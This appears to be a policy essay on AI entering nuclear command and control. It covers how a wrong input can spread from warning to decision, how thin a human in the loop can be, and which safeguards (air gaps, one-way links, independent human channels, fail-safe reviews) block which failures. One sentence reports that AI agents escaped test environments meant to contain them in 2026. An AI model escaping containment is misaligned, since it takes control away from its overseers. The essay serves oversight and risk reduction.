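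The planner receives the assessment and starts updating the response options. The planner now treats "unannounced" as an assumption, takes it as a sign of surprise and infers that more missiles may follow, so the planner gives higher priority to an option to strike the remaining launchers. To stop the error at this point, the planner would need to see where each assumption came from and ask which ones would change the plan if wrong. A planner who traced "unannounced" back to a single computer search might send someone to check it.

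Finally the leader hears that two kinds of sensor have confirmed the launches, that the other side gave no notice and that the military has options ready. The advisers all believe what they are reporting. A call to the other government could still reveal the exercise, and so could an adviser who had heard about it from an embassy. The missiles' paths will also eventually show where they are going, and a leader whose forces can survive an attack can wait to find out.

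No AI took part in warning assessment, planning or the decision, so a ban on AI in those three tasks would not have prevented the error. People can make the same error without AI. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice didn't reach the Russian radar crews, and their warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin before officers concluded that the rocket was no threat. An AI filter, however, applies the same mistaken ranking to every similar notice, and people may assume that it has missed nothing because it processes everything.

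### A chain with a person only at the end

Lin describes a more extreme arrangement. AI processes the satellite and radar data, and every later step is also automated until the national leader receives a recommendation marked as high-confidence and makes a decision. Lin observes that this technically satisfies a requirement for a human in the loop, or for human political control, but is "hardly reassuring". The leader has only the information the AI supplied, and people tend to defer to computers.

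In the case of the missed notice, three people handled the problem before it reached the leader. They did little better than Lin's automated chain because all three worked from the same incomplete information. Adding people to a chain protects the leader only if at least one of them has another source of information and the standing to contradict the rest.

Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" because they make officials think about what the person is supposed to do. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, questions whether even that phrase is clear enough. It asks what meaningful control would mean if leaders relied on AI-generated assessments, or if AI had sped up events so much that people needed AI to keep up.

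A stricter rule could explicitly exclude Lin's chain. It could give an officer a sensor feed that bypasses the AI and guarantee that the officer can speak to the leader before any decision. Exercises with planted errors could then test whether the leader hears about contradictions between the feed and the AI.

### What can hold the tasks apart

The case for separation starts with air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside systems, so an intruder on the internet can't log in directly. Nuclear forces have relied on this isolation for decades, and it surely stops many attacks. But Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, reached air-gapped machines. Wehsener and colleagues conclude that even in NC3 it is probably best to "assume breach", which means designing the system as if an intruder were already inside.

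Isolation also has to work against software the owner installed on purpose. In 2026, AI agents got out of test environments that were supposed to contain them.

A one-way link is a compromise between isolation and connection. One common design uses an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data can't physically flow back. A warning centre could use such a link to send data to a maintenance office, and nothing in the office could reach the centre through it. Operators of nuclear power stations use one-way links to protect control systems. How well they have worked in nuclear command is not public.

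Neither isolation nor one-way links would have helped with the missed notice. They control which machines can reach one another, but the tasks have to exchange information to be useful, and wrong information can travel over an approved link, or an officer can carry it by hand. They also don't stop a flaw in a model from affecting two isolated networks that both use it.

Independent human channels deal with that problem better and have the best record. In 1979 and 1980, officers recognised false alarms because they had direct sensor feeds and could phone the sensor sites. A leader would probably listen to such a channel, at least for now. In a table-top exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran, players had more confidence in human sources of decision support than in machine ones. The researchers didn't establish how large the difference was, and they expected that distrust of AI might fade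 as people got used to it. A human source is independent only if that person hasn't relied on the same AI, and the leader may have no way of knowing that.

The Future of Life Institute reports two proposals for requiring this kind of check. One is that no launch decision should rest on a single source of information, and the other is that intelligence from human sources should verify the information. The first is practical, but the second would be hard to meet in ten minutes because a human source inside another government can seldom answer that quickly.

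A system is separable in Lin's sense if it can run without its AI. That takes the old equipment, crews who have kept their skills, and enough staff to do the work the AI had taken over. A command could test this by switching the AI off without notice during an exercise and measuring how much slower and less accurate the crews became. No nuclear-armed state has published such a test. Even a successful test wouldn't show whether crews would know when to switch to the backup, because a wrong answer from the AI can look just like a right one.

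### Old equipment as a barrier

Much of the separation in today's American system is an unplanned result of the equipment's age. Hyten once told Congress that nuclear command and control was "robust, resilient, and ancient", and parts of it date from the 1960s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear C3 Upgrade Tops Modernization Priority List*. In 2020, some systems at the Minuteman III command centres still used 3.5-inch floppy disks. Such equipment cannot run a language model, and an intruder would struggle to reach it from outside.

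This protection is temporary. Hays notes that the change from analogue to digital equipment brings speed and flexibility but also new weaknesses in cyberspace. Old hardware can also gain new functions through software before it is replaced. For example, a team led by MITRE developed a new very-low-frequency radio signal, unrelated to AI, that engineers could install on existing receivers. This might save $200 million and put the signal into service three to four years early.

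The Air Force also wants to remove some of the barriers. Its planned AI tool for Minuteman III maintenance would put one interface over the roughly 60 disconnected systems that TechRadar describes. Their separation is inconvenient, but it keeps an error in one from spreading to the others. The systems will stay separate after modernisation only if someone designs and pays for that separation.

### Fail-safe reviews

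The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out a new kind of fail-safe review that takes account of AI. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear weapons and the systems around them are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In the organisation's September 2026 article, Isabelle Williams argues that governments have only a limited understanding of where AI is entering their nuclear systems. The people who build the leading models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

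Williams also thinks that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. A review of one piece of equipment at a time could miss all the problems described above. In the case of the missed notice, the filter, the warning display and the planning software would each pass inspection. Reviewers would find the fault only by following a single message from its arrival to the leader's desk and asking at each point who could still correct it.

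The United States has some experience with such reviews. A law for fiscal year 2022 ordered an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning system, and the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review endorsed it. The Congressional Research Service's account of the order doesn't report any findings. Congress passed the law before language models came into wide use, so legislators probably did not have them in mind. Another law requires the Pentagon to assess NC3's resilience to cyberattack every year, and the Pentagon could use those assessments to look for new AI connections.

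The table shows which measures would block each kind of spread. The entries are inferred from how the measures work, because few of the measures have a public record of testing in nuclear command.

| Measure | Wrong or missing data | Fault on a shared network | Flaw in common software | Gradual extension of a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | No | Mostly | No | Partly, if the new use needs a connection |
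| One-way link | No | In one direction | No | Partly, for the same reason |
| Independent human channel | Yes, if people consult it | Partly | Yes, if it avoids that software | Partly, by exposing bad results |
| Ability to run without the AI | Only after someone notices | Partly | Only after someone notices | Partly, if crews keep practising |
| Old hardware | No | Mostly, until replaced | Mostly, until replaced | Mostly, until replaced |
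| Fail-safe review | Yes, if reviewers follow the data | Yes, if they have a full map | Yes, if suppliers disclose their models | Yes, if they return often enough |

Reviews are the only measure that could address every column, but someone still has to fix the problems they find. Of the measures that work during a crisis, an independent human channel covers the most columns. It is also old and cheap, and it is easy to cut from a budget because in most years nothing happens to show its value.

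### What a rival can see

Even a country that kept its tasks perfectly separate would have trouble convincing other countries that it had. A rival can't inspect the software, so it can't tell whether an AI system only sorts images or also recommends targets. The satellites, contractors and speeches about speed that it sees may be the same in either case. Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a country is putting AI into nuclear command, or thinking about reducing human oversight, could be destabilising.

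The shared networks make this worse, as in Lin's example of an attack on satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. US officials have said that an attack on NC3 would be highly escalatory. To heed that warning, an adversary would need to know which systems count as NC3, and American estimates of their number differ by dozens.

Governments also have fewer ways to reassure one another than they did a year ago. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. The loss of New START didn't end any checks on AI, because its inspectors counted missiles and warheads and never examined software. But a planner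 who knows less about a rival's forces has more reason to assume the worst about the computers that direct them.

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful about AI than about nuclear arms control in general. It thinks concern about military AI has created momentum that might lead to new agreements, and it has started a project to identify measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, argued that promises to keep launch decisions in human hands could be stabilising even without verification, because countries that trusted one another not to build risky systems would have less incentive to build their own. This reasoning holds if countries already trust one another, but that trust normally comes from verification.

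A rival may find it easier to believe what it can observe. The Future of Life Institute mentions storing warheads apart from missiles, and said in 2023 that China, India and Pakistan did this. Moving warheads to missiles takes time and involves vehicles and guards that a satellite might detect. A country that stores them separately can't launch within minutes of a warning, whichever tasks it has given to AI.
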